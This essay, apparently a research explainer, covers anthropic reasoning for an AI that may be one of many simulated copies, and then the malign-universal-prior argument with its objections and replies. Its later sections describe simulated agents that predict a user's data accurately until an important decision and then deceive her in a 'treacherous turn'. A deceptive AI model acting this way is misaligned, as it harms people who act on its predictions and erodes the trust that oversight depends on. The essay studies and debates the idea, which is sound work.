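Neal's own proposal, full non-indexical conditioning, is to update on everything you remember, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists". Beauty's memories include so many trivial details that any given awakening has only a tiny chance ε of matching them all. The chance that at least one awakening matches is therefore ε under heads and almost exactly 2ε under tails. This gives her a credence of 1/3 in heads, the same as SIA, without requiring her to pick a reference class.

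The two methods give different answers when exact duplicates are likely, because a second person with identical memories doesn't change the fact that someone has them. Neal set aside universes large enough to contain such duplicates. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Brian Tomasik finds that the method works well for small finite cases but runs into problems in a sufficiently large multiverse. The problem is more immediate for an AI, since anyone with its weights can make an exact duplicate.

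Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that Neal's method is presumptuous too. Suppose Alice doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Neal's method makes her 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand, merely from the fact that she exists. They therefore multiply the probability that Alice exists by the probability that a random draw from all observers would select her. Her existence then counts only against theories on which there would probably be no observers at all.

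This brings back the reference class, which Brewer and colleagues consider mostly harmless. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and wonders what share of people are Welsh. She can imagine being drawn from Wales and the United States, or from the United Kingdom and North America. The formulas look different, but each contains a proportion, and the proportion for the larger class equals the proportion for the smaller class multiplied by a further proportion. She reaches the same conclusions with either class, as long as it is large enough for her question. The doomsday argument still applies in this scheme, in a form they regard as mild.

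A different approach, UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), extends the universal prior from worlds to observers. Hal Finney summarised it in *UD + ASSA* (2005). Its hypotheses are programs that output an observer-moment, a brief stretch of one observer's experience. Advocates usually picture such a program as having two parts, one that generates a world and one that locates the observer in it. The universal prior penalises the length of both parts, so if one of two identical copies of an observer takes three fewer bits to locate, it gets eight times the weight of the other, even though their experiences are the same.

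It is hard to see why you should be more likely to be an observer who is easier to point to. Weighting observers this way does handle infinite populations, because the weights still add up to a finite total, whereas SIA breaks down if the expected number of observers is infinite. But the length of the shortest program that points to an observer depends on the reference machine, as it does for the universal prior, and nobody knows what the shortest programs are.

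### A thousand copies

In 2003 Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become able to run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, almost none of those that can do so run many, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. If the first two are false, the third follows because, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), simulated minds would then vastly outnumber the original ones and nobody could tell from their own experience which kind they were.

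An AI can face a smaller version of this. Suppose it assigns 1% probability to a hypothesis in which 1,000 simulated copies of its situation exist alongside the real system, and 99% to one in which only the real system exists. How likely is it that the AI is simulated?

Under SIA, the first hypothesis gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01, and the second gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The 1,000 simulated copies account for 10 of the total weight of 11, so the probability that the AI is simulated is about 91%. Under SSA, with those in the AI's situation as the reference class, the first hypothesis keeps its 1% probability. If that hypothesis is true, the AI is almost certainly one of the copies, so the probability that it is simulated is about 1%.

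If a hypothesis with prior probability p contains n simulated copies of the system, and there is one real system whether or not the hypothesis is true, the odds of being simulated under SIA are pn to one. A one-in-a-million hypothesis with a billion copies therefore gives odds of 1,000 to one. Under SSA with the narrow class, the probability of being simulated never exceeds p, however large n is.

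The other approaches don't settle on a number in between. Each can give either answer, depending on details that may seem irrelevant:

| Method | Probability that the AI is simulated |
| --- | --- |
| SIA | about 91% |
| SSA, counting only those in its situation | about 1% |
| SSA, also counting a million other observers who exist on both hypotheses | about 91% |
| Neal's method, if the copies are exact | about 1% |
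| Neal's method, if each copy's memories include its own random details | about 91% |
| UDASSA, if each copy is as easy to locate as the real system | about 91% |
| UDASSA, if each copy takes ten more bits to locate | about 1% |

The third row shows most clearly that the choice of class matters. With a million bystanders in the class, about one member in 1,000 is in the AI's situation if the copies exist, and one in a million if they don't. This raises the odds that the copies exist by nearly as much as SIA does. If Brewer and colleagues' advice to use a large class carries over to exact copies, it leads to 91%.

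No observation the AI can make in this situation can show which rule it should use. All 1,001 systems receive the same inputs, and the real system would receive them even if there were no copies. A trustworthy message saying "you are the real one" would let the AI distinguish itself from the copies, but the two rules would still disagree. The SIA reasoner would return to a 1% probability that the copies exist. The SSA reasoner would lower its probability to about one in 100,000, because only one of the 1,001 systems would get such a message if the copies existed.

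Perhaps there is no right answer. Emily Adlam, in *Against Self-Location* (2024), separates uncertainty about what the world is like from uncertainty about which of several identical observers in one world you are. Her example of the second kind is Elga's Dr Evil, who receives a credible message that a perfect duplicate of him exists. There are physical facts about Dr Evil and about the duplicate, but no process assigned "him" to one body or the other, so there is no further fact for his probabilities to track. Adlam concludes that any consistent way of dividing the probabilities is rational. On that view, the AI may have good reasons for its 1%, but it can assign as much or as little of that 1% as it likes to being a copy. She adds that when people bet using such probabilities, the numbers only encode their practical goals.

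### Betting without the probability

Stuart Armstrong built a decision theory on much the same idea. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017), he asks the most Beauty should pay for a coupon, offered at each awakening, that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

Her awakenings are indistinguishable, so she will make the same choice at each. Armstrong has her choose the policy on Sunday, using only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2. If she buys at price x, she loses x once under heads and gains 1 − x twice under tails. If she adds up the gains and losses, the expected total is

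$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12 \times 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x$$

which is positive up to a price of about 67p. If she regards the two awakenings as different people and cares about their average gain, the expected value is

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - x$$

and she should stop at 50p. The first Beauty bets as if she accepted SIA, the second as if she accepted SSA. Neither needed a probability of being in any particular awakening. Armstrong extends this to cases with no Sunday, where the researchers create one or two Beauties from scratch, on the principle that how a problem came about shouldn't affect the decision.

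Her behaviour wouldn't reveal which rule she accepts, either. Suppose she accepts SSA but counts her choice as evidence of what she does at the other awakening. She gives tails a probability of 1/2, expects to buy twice if it is tails, and pays up to 67p. Suppose instead she accepts SIA but counts only what this one purchase causes. She gives tails a probability of 2/3 and also pays up to 67p. Testers who watched an AI make such bets could learn the price it would pay without learning its anthropic theory.

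The same approach makes the earlier puzzles less strange. A philosopher who cares about everyone's total winnings will bet heavily on the crowded universe, because a trillion times as many philosophers there will place the same winning bet, but a selfish philosopher, on the most natural reading of "selfish", won't. The doomsday argument becomes a result of caring about average winnings, since £1 raises the average more when there are fewer people. An agent that cares about the average need not believe extinction is any more likely to prefer a coupon that pays on some unrelated event over an equally likely one that pays only if humanity survives.

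SIA's drawback remains, though, because the philosopher who adds up winnings still bases his decisions mainly on the crowded universe, however strongly the experiments count against it. Armstrong considers this no more counterintuitive than ordinary expected-value reasoning with huge stakes and tiny probabilities, but many people find that reasoning counterintuitive too.

### What a user could answer

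Suppose someone offers the AI a coupon that pays its user £1 if the 1,000 copies exist. Each simulated copy gets the same offer for its own simulated user. If the AI values every user's gains equally and adds them up, it should pay up to 91p. If it averages them, or cares only about the real user, it should pay up to 1p.

This helps with intent alignment because a user who has never heard of SSA or SIA may well still have a view on whether simulated people's money should count for as much as hers. If she says that only the real world matters, the AI can ignore its simulated copies' choices when deciding whether to warn her about a food additive, because those choices don't affect her. This assumes that the simulators don't act on what the copies do in order to influence the AI. The AI can then act as if it were certain that it is real, whether or not SIA is right.

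Her answer may rest on facts she doesn't know. If the simulated users aren't conscious, she may see no reason to count them. If they are, the AI needs to know how many there are, and it may not be able to tell from the number of running programs. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) asks whether an AI and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical artificial environments, would be two conscious beings or one. If they would be one, the 1,000 copies might add very little to the total. Asking the user which view she holds would be like asking her for a prior.

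The instruction to help "my user" is also ambiguous. Armstrong compares two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but want different things because they live in different countries. Copies of an assistant that each want to help "my user" are in the same position if each has a different user. Armstrong found that how selfish agents bet depends on what counts as the same self. If an agent values only the particular body it has, it bets like a believer in SIA. If it values whichever psychologically identical agent happens to exist, it bets like a believer in SSA. An assistant devoted to "my user" has the same problem, and the instruction "do what your user wants" doesn't resolve it.

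Armstrong's theory is also incomplete for agents that aren't identical. Identical copies can work out a joint policy because they know they will all choose alike. Two assistants with different users may both gain by coordinating but disagree about who should get more, and the theory can't recommend anything until there is an agreed way to divide the gains. Updated versions of an AI, or copies with different memories, could easily be in this position.

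Sometimes the user wants to know what to believe rather than how to bet. If she asks the AI how likely it is that the AI is in a simulation, Armstrong's theory gives no answer. The AI could tell her that the hypothesis with copies has a prior probability of 1%, that one rule raises this to 91%, and that another leaves it at about 1%. If Adlam is right, the AI has no further fact to report.

The 1% also depends on the AI's prior. Armstrong's calculations start from the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, which are easy to agree on when a fair coin decides between them. It is harder to agree on the probability that somebody is running 1,000 copies of an AI, because no coin toss decides it. If the prior gave that hypothesis 50% instead of 1%, even an AI that cared only about its real user would pay up to 50p for the coupon.

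## How could simulated adversaries steer a reasoner that uses the universal prior?

The universal prior assigns a probability to somebody running copies of an AI, even if no person can say what that probability is. In a 2016 blog post, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, Christiano argued that such hypotheses probably make up most of the prior's weight when somebody uses it for an important decision. Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent life evolves. Some of that life might want influence in other universes. It could look for people who make decisions with the universal prior, and arrange for its universe to output the data those people are receiving. The program describing that universe would then predict their data perfectly until an important decision, and after that predict whatever served the ends of the life inside it.

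A prior is malign if its predictions in important cases are controlled by hypotheses that contain agents with their own goals. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates Christiano's argument with more examples and some rough numbers.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which people own an impossibly powerful computer that can run the universal prior. They feed it data from a sensor, then seal a woman in a room to think about a hard question for a year, after which the sensor will record her answer. On the first day, they have the computer predict that answer, and they act on the prediction. If most of the weight belongs to programs containing agents with their own agenda, the predicted answer will be a message those agents chose. The message might be the code of a program to run next, which is Xu's example of a decision that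 outsiders would want to control. An AI assistant could pass the message on while trying as hard as it can to help.

### What it takes to find one sensor

The designers hope the prediction will come from the intended hypothesis, in which the data come from the ordinary physical world. Xu considers several programs that would predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and her surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. The third may well be the shortest, because a young universe is easier to describe than a planet with cities on it. It would take an extremely long time to run, but running time doesn't affect a program's weight.

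A program that runs the whole universe must still locate the typing within it. In Christiano's camera example, the program likewise has to specify where the camera is, how it moves through space and how it turns light into bits. Picking one of a trillion equally accessible places takes about 40 bits. Singling out Earth among the planets is already fairly complicated, and singling out one sensor on Earth is much more complicated.

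This leaves room for a shorter program that works indirectly. Xu compares it to an imaginary programming language, python^10, which ignores any letter outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Writing a long program this way would be tedious. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code, so the shortest version of almost any long program is ordinary Python in quotation marks, with only the exec command typed in repeated letters. If python^10 had some safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, these shortest programs would bypass it. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs the sensor's data might run a completely different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate this one.

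### How small a universe can be

Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and how many of its neighbours are on, yet very complicated patterns can develop. People who compete to write the shortest programs have implemented it in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the 6-byte program, which a friend told him contains only about 4 bytes of information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for a rule that reads off one cell at regular intervals. He estimates the total at about 16 bytes (128 bits), with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

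The size of the starting pattern is the least certain of these figures. Xu's evidence is that the smallest pattern that grows forever has 10 cells, and that a 12-cell pattern can copy itself in HighLife, a variant of the game, but neither pattern is anywhere near intelligent. An 8-by-8 square allows about 18 billion billion patterns, and one of them may eventually lead to intelligent life, but nobody knows. Christiano was also guessing when he suggested that Turing machines (very simple abstract computers) probably need only two to four internal states to produce universes hospitable to life.

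The argument can still hold if many of the guesses are wrong, though, because one suitable universe is enough. The program that simulates it only has to be shorter than the other programs that predict the data equally well. The universe's inhabitants add nothing to the program's length, because they evolve as it runs and don't have to be described in its code.

### Writing to an output they can't see

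Given enough time, intelligent life might come to control most of its universe. To affect the universal prior, that life must control the part of the universe that the program outputs. Xu imagines a program that simulates our own universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could make this program output any message by moving the iron on and off the Moon.

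That program is long and so has very little weight. But a civilisation that fully understood its own physics could work out which output rules are shortest and take control of the places those rules read. Inhabitants of the Game of Life might choose the cells that were on at the start, because those are easy to specify. They couldn't observe which rule was in use, but they wouldn't need to, because each combination of their physics with an output rule is a separate program in the prior, and they could write to many places at once.

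In 2021, Christiano described such a civilisation in a comment on Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. It performs physics experiments at enormous energies, builds giant structures and fills space with cameras, all in the hope that some output rule will pick up the message. It never learns whether any of this worked. (Cohen thinks that the inhabitants of such a universe would know far too little about the output to control it.)

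In Christiano's story, the adversaries' motive comes from discovering that a Turing machine with 22 states can describe their entire physics. They find this odd because Turing machines seem to them a peculiar product of computer science, not a natural basis for a universe. They take it as a clue that they may exist only in the calculations of somebody using a universal prior, perhaps in a universe that matters more than theirs, and they devote a tiny share of their resources to influencing that universe.

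The argument would change little if most civilisations never tried to steer the reasoner. If one in 1,000 tries, the hypothesis loses a factor of 1,000 in prior weight, or about 10 bits. A civilisation could also choose randomly whether to try, with a 1% chance of doing so, for a penalty of about 7 bits. Both penalties are small compared with the length of a program that has to locate a camera.

### Whose data to send

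The agents in such a universe gain nothing by outputting data that nobody uses, so they simulate other universes to find people who use the universal prior for important decisions. In a passage quoted in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano says the agents then pick one of these users at random and output what they expect her sensor to record. They are more likely to pick users whose decisions matter more to the agents, and users whose version of the universal prior favours the agents' own universe.

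Let q(x) be the probability that they pick a user whose data are x. If it takes b bits to specify their universe and the output location, the two hypotheses have roughly these weights:

$$\text{simulators: } 2^{-b}\,q(x) \qquad\qquad \text{intended: } 2^{-(\text{physics}+\text{pointer})}$$

The simulators' program doesn't describe the user's physics, planet or sensor. The simulators work those out themselves, which takes a great deal of computation but doesn't make the program longer. The program needs extra bits only to specify which user's data it outputs, for example by reading one output location rather than another. With a trillion equally important users, that takes about 40 bits, however hard each user's sensor is to locate in her own universe. A sensor that guides a crucial decision is as hard to locate there as the pebble next to it, but the simulators choose only among sensors that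 guide important decisions.

Christiano calls this advantage the anthropic update. The simulators can reason from the fact that somebody is feeding these data into this particular prior. *Some problems with making induction benign* points out that Solomonoff's method can't do this by itself, because its formula weights programs by their length alone. Xu tried to estimate the size of the update. He guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that suits the simulators, which saves them 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in 1,000 is important enough to interest them, they save another 10 bits.

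Christiano also had a more general reason for expecting the simulators to do well. If they have done their work properly, q matches how often each string of data turns up across all important uses of the universal prior, weighted by importance. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and no distribution has a higher average log score than the true one. As the data narrow down who is receiving them, q should therefore do at least as well, on average, as anything else in the prior. Christiano thought the simulators' initial share might be more than one in a million or one in a billion, once programs that do nothing interesting are set aside. Even if their share were one in a billion, a 30-bit advantage in predicting the data would bring them level.

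This average covers all important users, so it doesn't show that the simulators win in any particular case. A user whose decisions don't interest the simulators gets very little of q and is correspondingly safer.

### Correct until the decision

Learning eliminates every program that gets a single bit wrong, so the simulators have to predict accurately until they are ready to use their influence. Christiano calls their use of it the treacherous turn. In the sealed-room case, the simulators' program and the intended hypothesis agree about everything the sensor records before the woman's answer, then predict different answers. A year later her real answer eliminates the simulators' program, but by then people have acted on the message.

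This is compatible with Solomonoff's theorem, which limits the total error of the universal prior. The theorem assumes that the learner sees each true bit before it predicts the next. Under that assumption, the simulators cause roughly one large error, because the first wrong bit would expose them. But the people in the example asked for the whole answer before seeing any of it, so a single error in the theorem's sense is enough to replace the entire message.

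A program that predicts correctly and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The deception would add length if somebody had to write it in, but Xu points out that the simulators' program contains only some laws, a starting pattern and an output rule. The plan to deceive arises when the program runs, much as chess arose in this universe without being mentioned in the laws of physics.

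The simulators lose some weight if they disagree about what to do. Christiano expected some of them to keep making accurate predictions forever. If only one in eight chose to deceive a particular user, the deceptive predictions would lose 3 bits of weight.

### Laws, starting conditions and a pointer

Wei Dai gave a version of the argument that makes the comparison easier to see. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes it at length. Wyeth calls the user's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Dai assumes for simplicity that both have the same laws of physics, P, but different starting conditions, S. With K for description length, and K(A | B) for the extra bits needed to describe A once B is known, the shortest programs have lengths

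$$\begin{aligned}
\text{real Predictoria:}\quad & K(P) + K(S_{\text{Pred}}\mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the planet}\mid \ldots)\\
\text{one simulation:}\quad & K(P) + K(S_{\text{Adv}}\mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the simulation}\mid \ldots)
\end{aligned}$$

The dots stand for the laws and starting conditions already given. Dai supposes that Adversaria's inhabitants have colonised their universe and can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once, each a full-scale physical replica with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events. The replicas and nanobots add nothing to K(S_Adv | P), because they result from letting Adversaria's history run. Both programs have the same laws, their starting conditions should be about equally simple, and each pointer has to pick out one place in a vast universe. So each replica gets about as much weight as the real Predictoria, and a trillion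 of them together get a trillion times as much.

UDASSA, the extension of the universal prior to observers, applies this reasoning to copies that are as easy to locate as the original. Dai adds a reason to think they would be. His argument also requires civilisations like Predictoria's to turn into civilisations like Adversaria's fairly often. A trillion replicas contribute about 40 bits, but if only one civilisation in a million went on to build them, about 20 of those bits would be lost.

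The number of replicas that match the user's experience needn't fall as time passes. Once the nanobots have interfered in a replica, it no longer matches what she sees, but Adversaria can shut it down and use the same resources to start a new one from the point that undisturbed history has reached.

Wyeth drops the assumption that both universes have the same laws. The question is then roughly whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to describe than a pointer to the user's sensor. Adversaria doesn't need most of the pointer's bits, because its inhabitants simulate only places where somebody is making decisions. Without that restriction, the data could equally come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. Wyeth found it unclear which takes more bits, the physics or the pointer.

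### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the comparison works. The simulators' universe is as complicated as the user's, and the table lists two possible values for the complexity added by choosing her as the target.

| Bits needed for | Intended hypothesis | Simulators, cheap target | Simulators, expensive target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics, including starting conditions | 300 | 300 | 300 |
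| Pointer to the sensor | 150 | none | none |
| Output location | none | 40 | 40 |
| Choice of target | none | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 450 | 400 | 460 |

If choosing the target takes 60 bits, the simulators' program is 50 bits shorter and gets 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times the weight. The user would be practically certain of whatever answer the simulators chose. The table leaves out the possibility that few civilisations make the attempt. If only one in 1,000 does, the simulators' advantage falls by about 10 bits, but is still about a trillion to one.

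If the simulators' hypothesis takes 120 bits, perhaps because they have vastly more users to choose from, the intended hypothesis has 2^10 times its weight, and the simulators' answer gets a probability of about 0.1%. But the weights of separate programs add up, so about 1,000 more universes like theirs, with simulators who all want the same answer, would make that answer about as probable as the intended one.

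The real constants are unknown, and the plausible values vary by much more than 50 bits. Xu's range for a universe, its starting pattern and its output rule is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits; the table uses 340 bits. At 80 bits, the simulators would win easily even with the target that takes more bits to specify, and at 8,000 they would have no chance. The outcome depends mainly on the shortest suitable universe, and nobody knows its length.

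More computing power might not settle the matter. Finding a program gives an upper limit on a description length, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists. The lengths also depend on the reference machine, and switching to one that adds 60 bits to the simulators' program and none to the intended one would reverse a 50-bit lead. (David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the worry doesn't really depend on the universal prior at all.)

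Nor can the user find out by collecting more data before she decides, because both programs predict all of it correctly.

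## Does the malign-prior argument succeed?

Nobody can calculate the program lengths that would decide whether simulated beings could control the universal prior's predictions, so most critics dispute other steps in Christiano's argument. They doubt that these beings would know enough to influence the prior, would try to, or would keep their influence once real data came in. Others accept these steps but deny that the result is a problem. None of the objections refutes the argument outright, but some narrow the situations in which it could work.

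### Simulating what no program can compute

The blogger nostalgebraist raised the most basic difficulty in 2024. The simulators have to search other universes for people who use the universal prior. But the simulators live inside a computer program, and no program can compute the universal prior. If those people really do use it, their universe contains something the simulators can't simulate. If they use a computable substitute, the simulators can study them, but the substitute may not give the simulators any weight.

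According to nostalgebraist, the malign-prior argument probably fails. A prior that people would want to use has to give answers in a reasonable time, so it should favour fast programs. The simulators' program is extremely slow, because it has to run a universe until life evolves and then run the simulations that this life makes of other universes. The simulators therefore have significant weight only in a prior they can't study.

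The simulators would also face a loop, because to see what the substitute will predict they would have to run it, and one of the programs it runs contains them. Each pass through the loop is slower than the last, since every universe includes many irrelevant galaxies as well as the computer that matters. By the time their simulation reached the moment when somebody read their output, that moment would be in their own past.

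A commenter replied that the simulators can influence a process without running it. Similarly, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and act to win their trust, without building a replica of the government and the other nine experts.

This didn't satisfy nostalgebraist, because a very close approximation can still give a completely different result. An engineer who treats air as having no viscosity will miss the thin layer that forms around a wing at any viscosity above zero. The simulators' approximate prior might contain simulators with a cruder approximation, and so on, and the errors might grow at each level. The commenter thought they probably wouldn't, because cruder models of the deeper levels often work well. A chess program can't fully model its opponent modeling it in turn, but it plays well even if it treats moves deep in the game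 as random. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model that could settle the question.

For the sealed-room example, the simulators need much less than this. Ordinary physics produces everything the sensor records before the first question, and they can simulate that physics. They have to guess that somebody is about to ask the universal prior something and act on the answer, but they don't have to know what it would predict, so the objection fails in this case. The objection is stronger when a user has consulted the prior every day for years, because her data then depend partly on its earlier predictions, which the simulators can only approximate.

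### Awkward outputs and expensive simulations

In 2018 another blogger, X4vier, doubted that the simulators could control the part of their universe that the program outputs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives an example from the Game of Life. One of the simplest output rules is to read a particular cell at every step from the beginning. Nobody is alive then, so the program outputs a long stretch of junk before anyone can take over the cell.

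Christiano replied that the intended hypothesis has the same problem, because the simplest ways of reading bits out of our universe don't give the data from one particular camera either. Xu adds that a rule that starts reading after some enormous number of steps needn't be much longer than one that starts at once, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

X4vier pointed out that specifying the camera takes up nearly all of the intended hypothesis's length, so the simulators win only if their own output is much easier to specify. Christiano thought it was, since they can use whichever output they can control that is easiest to specify, and can concentrate on important decisions without the program having to define "important". X4vier eventually agreed.

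A better objection, suggested by X4vier, is that the simulators might prefer to use their computing power for other things they value, such as simulating happy copies of themselves. Christiano answered that they could do the work once and send the results to many outputs, and that a few very large universes whose inhabitants were interested in small ones would be enough. But he conceded that an exact simulation of the user's history might predict her data much better than a rough one, and might take a great deal of computing power.

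This could erase the simulators' lead. Suppose the sensor picks up noise that only an exact simulation could reproduce, and the simulators can run only a rough one. They can then only guess each bit of noise, so each bit halves the weight of their hypothesis. The intended hypothesis loses no weight if the physics is deterministic, because its program runs the real history, however long that takes. In the invented example above, 50 bits of noise would cancel the simulators' 50-bit lead, and a camera would supply that much almost immediately.

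Christiano accepted that the universal prior might therefore be benign once someone had updated it on real data. He thought this wouldn't help people who only reason about what the prior would predict, because they can't tell an exact simulation from a rough one any better than the simulators can.

### Adversaries who disagree

X4vier also thought that competition would leave each civilisation with very little influence. Different universes would produce beings with different goals, and for every civilisation pushing a decision one way, another might push it back. If they all foresaw this, they might not try to influence the decision.

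However, cancelling wouldn't restore the intended answer. Suppose 1,000 civilisations have equal weight and want 1,000 different answers, and together they outweigh the intended hypothesis by 2^50 to one. Each of their answers gets a probability of about 0.1%, and the intended answer gets about one in a quadrillion, so the user still has no useful prediction. If she acts on the most likely answer, a civilisation with slightly more weight than the others gets the answer it wanted.

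The claim that they wouldn't try is more serious, but Christiano replied that if so few civilisations tried that the prior was benign, any that did try would gain a lot of influence using very few resources. More would join in until the returns no longer justified the resources, and he thought simulators would hold a large majority of the weight by then. He also expected civilisations that can't communicate to reach compromises by working out what the others would agree to, though he acknowledged that few people share this view.

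Xu suggests two other ways around the problem. A hundred rivals of equal weight could each make the attempt with a probability of 1%, which gives each a hundredth of the resources on average. Or there may be little competition, because weight falls so steeply with length that one simple universe could have most of the influence over a given decision.

So disagreement among simulators doesn't protect the user much. Xu's post raises a different consideration that might. If reasoners everywhere conclude that the universal prior is malign, they will refuse to make decisions with it, and then nobody has a reason to spend resources on influencing it, so the prior would be safe as long as hardly anyone used it. This argument fails if some universe has so much computing power that people start using a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody thinks of it.

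### What the simulators can know

Michael Cohen responded in 2021 that the inhabitants of a simulated universe don't know enough to control the output of the program running it. He pictured each program as a Turing machine that runs the universe on its work tapes and writes to an output tape it never reads. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants can't observe it. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. Cohen concluded that the inhabitants, however intelligent, can't deliberately make the next bit a 1, because they have no idea which machine they are in.

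He thought they might at most infer that their output has matched somebody's data so far, since otherwise nobody would still be running them. In that case they should carry on as normal, because a deliberate error would end their simulation.

Christiano's story in reply, about high-energy experiments and giant structures, describes how a civilisation might write to many possible outputs at once. His reply about ones and zeros is simpler. Suppose the user's data so far are x and the simulators want her to expect a 1 next, so they write x followed by a 1. On a machine that swaps ones and zeros, the output is x with every bit reversed, followed by a 0. That doesn't match her data, so she will already have ruled that program out. A wrong guess about the code therefore wastes the simulators' attempt but never makes them push in the wrong direction. This seems to answer the symmetry argument completely.

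The simulators can waste many attempts. Their success depends on whether the outputs they can control are simpler to specify than the camera's. Christiano illustrated this with arbitrary numbers. If a fraction 2^-1000 of all output rules read off one particular camera, perhaps 2^-600 read off the highest-energy events in the universe, which a civilisation could arrange. That would give the simulators a 400-bit advantage. He challenged Cohen to describe a rule that outputs a camera's data and is at least as simple as any rule whose output a civilisation could control.

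Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether the simulators could save resources by acting only with some small probability. Cohen objected that this reduces the benefit as much as it reduces the resources used. Christiano replied that the benefit isn't proportional to the simulators' weight. If they outweigh the intended hypothesis by 1,000 to one, they have 99.9% of the posterior, and if they halve their chance of acting, they still have 99.8%.

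Cohen had another objection, which has lasted better. The simulators owe much of their success to the anthropic update, meaning that they predict only data that somebody is feeding into this prior for an important decision. But a program could do the same thing directly, by sampling from the data that matter to important decision-makers, with no simulated life in it and nobody to deceive the user later. Cohen estimated how many bits each approach would take:

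| What the program needs | Cohen's estimate in bits | His range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beings with goals evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't started before they evolve | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important users' data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with simulators** | **96** | |
| **Making the anthropic update directly** | **30** | 18–100 |

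On these figures the harmless program gets 2^66 times the weight of the simulators. Cohen later lowered the 40 to 25, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits. (The ranges are where he thought his own estimates would probably end up if he spent an hour on them.)

Christiano reached the opposite conclusion. The two decisions in the table together take 20 bits, which implies that only about one civilisation in a million makes the attempt. He found that fraction surprisingly low but not indefensible. He also doubted that the direct program was so short. It has to search through possible worlds for important decisions, and he thought it would be easier to search for signals that some civilisation had designed to be found, but a program that did so would put the simulators back in control.

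Neither could measure these quantities. Cohen is wrong that the simulators can't control the output, but the harmless competitor he describes might still beat them.

### What learning removes

Solomonoff's error bound looks like a strong defence, since it guarantees that the universal prior learns any computable pattern. If μ is the true distribution, ξ the universal prior, and x_{<t} the bits before the t-th one, the bound is

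$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The proof starts from the fact that ξ gives every string at least 2 to the minus K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it (ignoring a constant, as before). A learner's surprise at a bit is the number of times you would have to halve 1 to get the probability the learner gave that bit. Over the whole sequence, a learner using ξ can therefore expect at most K(μ) bits more surprise than an expert who knows μ. This excess is the sum of the excesses at each step, and the squared gap at each step is at most (ln 2)/2 times the expected excess there, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality.

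In the invented example, the intended hypothesis takes 450 bits, so the squared errors add up to at most about 156. A learner that is almost certain of a 1 and sees a 0 makes a squared error of about 1. The simulators need only one such error, if it falls on the right decision, and the bound allows many.

Counting surprise gives a tighter limit. If the simulators outweigh the intended hypothesis by 2^50 to one, the learner's surprise is about 50 bits when the true answer contradicts them. Its total surprise can never exceed 450 bits, so at most eight more errors of that size can follow, but this limit is no reassurance if the first error is catastrophic.

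People still disagree about whether the malign-prior argument succeeds. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a sceptic about the bound offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how it could rule out agents with goals of their own. Someone replied by restating the bound. The sceptic already knew it and answered, it seems correctly, that such agents predict very well on average, so they stay well within the bound, and that they can choose when to be wrong.

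John Wentworth, reviewing Xu's post, argued that enough data must eventually remove the agents' influence in any computable world. Christiano replied that the agents can save their errors for important decisions on which the user gets no feedback, or gets it too late. He agreed that a malign prior doesn't matter much if the user gets feedback on every important decision and has time to recover from a mistake. Someone who asks for a weather forecast every day is therefore fairly safe, because each deception reduces the agents' weight and does her limited harm. The people who act on the sealed-room prediction a year before the real answer arrives don't have this protection.

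Wyeth makes a subtler version of the learning objection. A full description of a simulation must specify when the simulators will intervene, and the moments they would choose have short descriptions. Few descriptions are short, so these moments must become rare over time. For example, fewer than 2^31 moments can have descriptions of 30 bits or less, so if a moment is one second, they make up less than one in 500 of the seconds in the first 35,000 years. After enough time without an intervention, the user should conclude that she isn't in a simulation of this kind.

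But "enough" may be very long. 2^31 seconds is 68 years, so under the same limit every second of most people's lives could have a short description. Wyeth acknowledges that fear of the simulators could influence people for many years, particularly around important events.

Wei Dai's restarted simulations weaken the objection further because they maintain the number of replicas that match the user's experience. A program may need more bits to locate the new replicas, which exist later in the simulators' history. But if the simulators start one batch a day for 1,000 years, picking out one of the 365,000 batches takes about 18 bits. Simulators who began 50 bits ahead would still be about 32 bits ahead at the end.

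### Perhaps the prior is right

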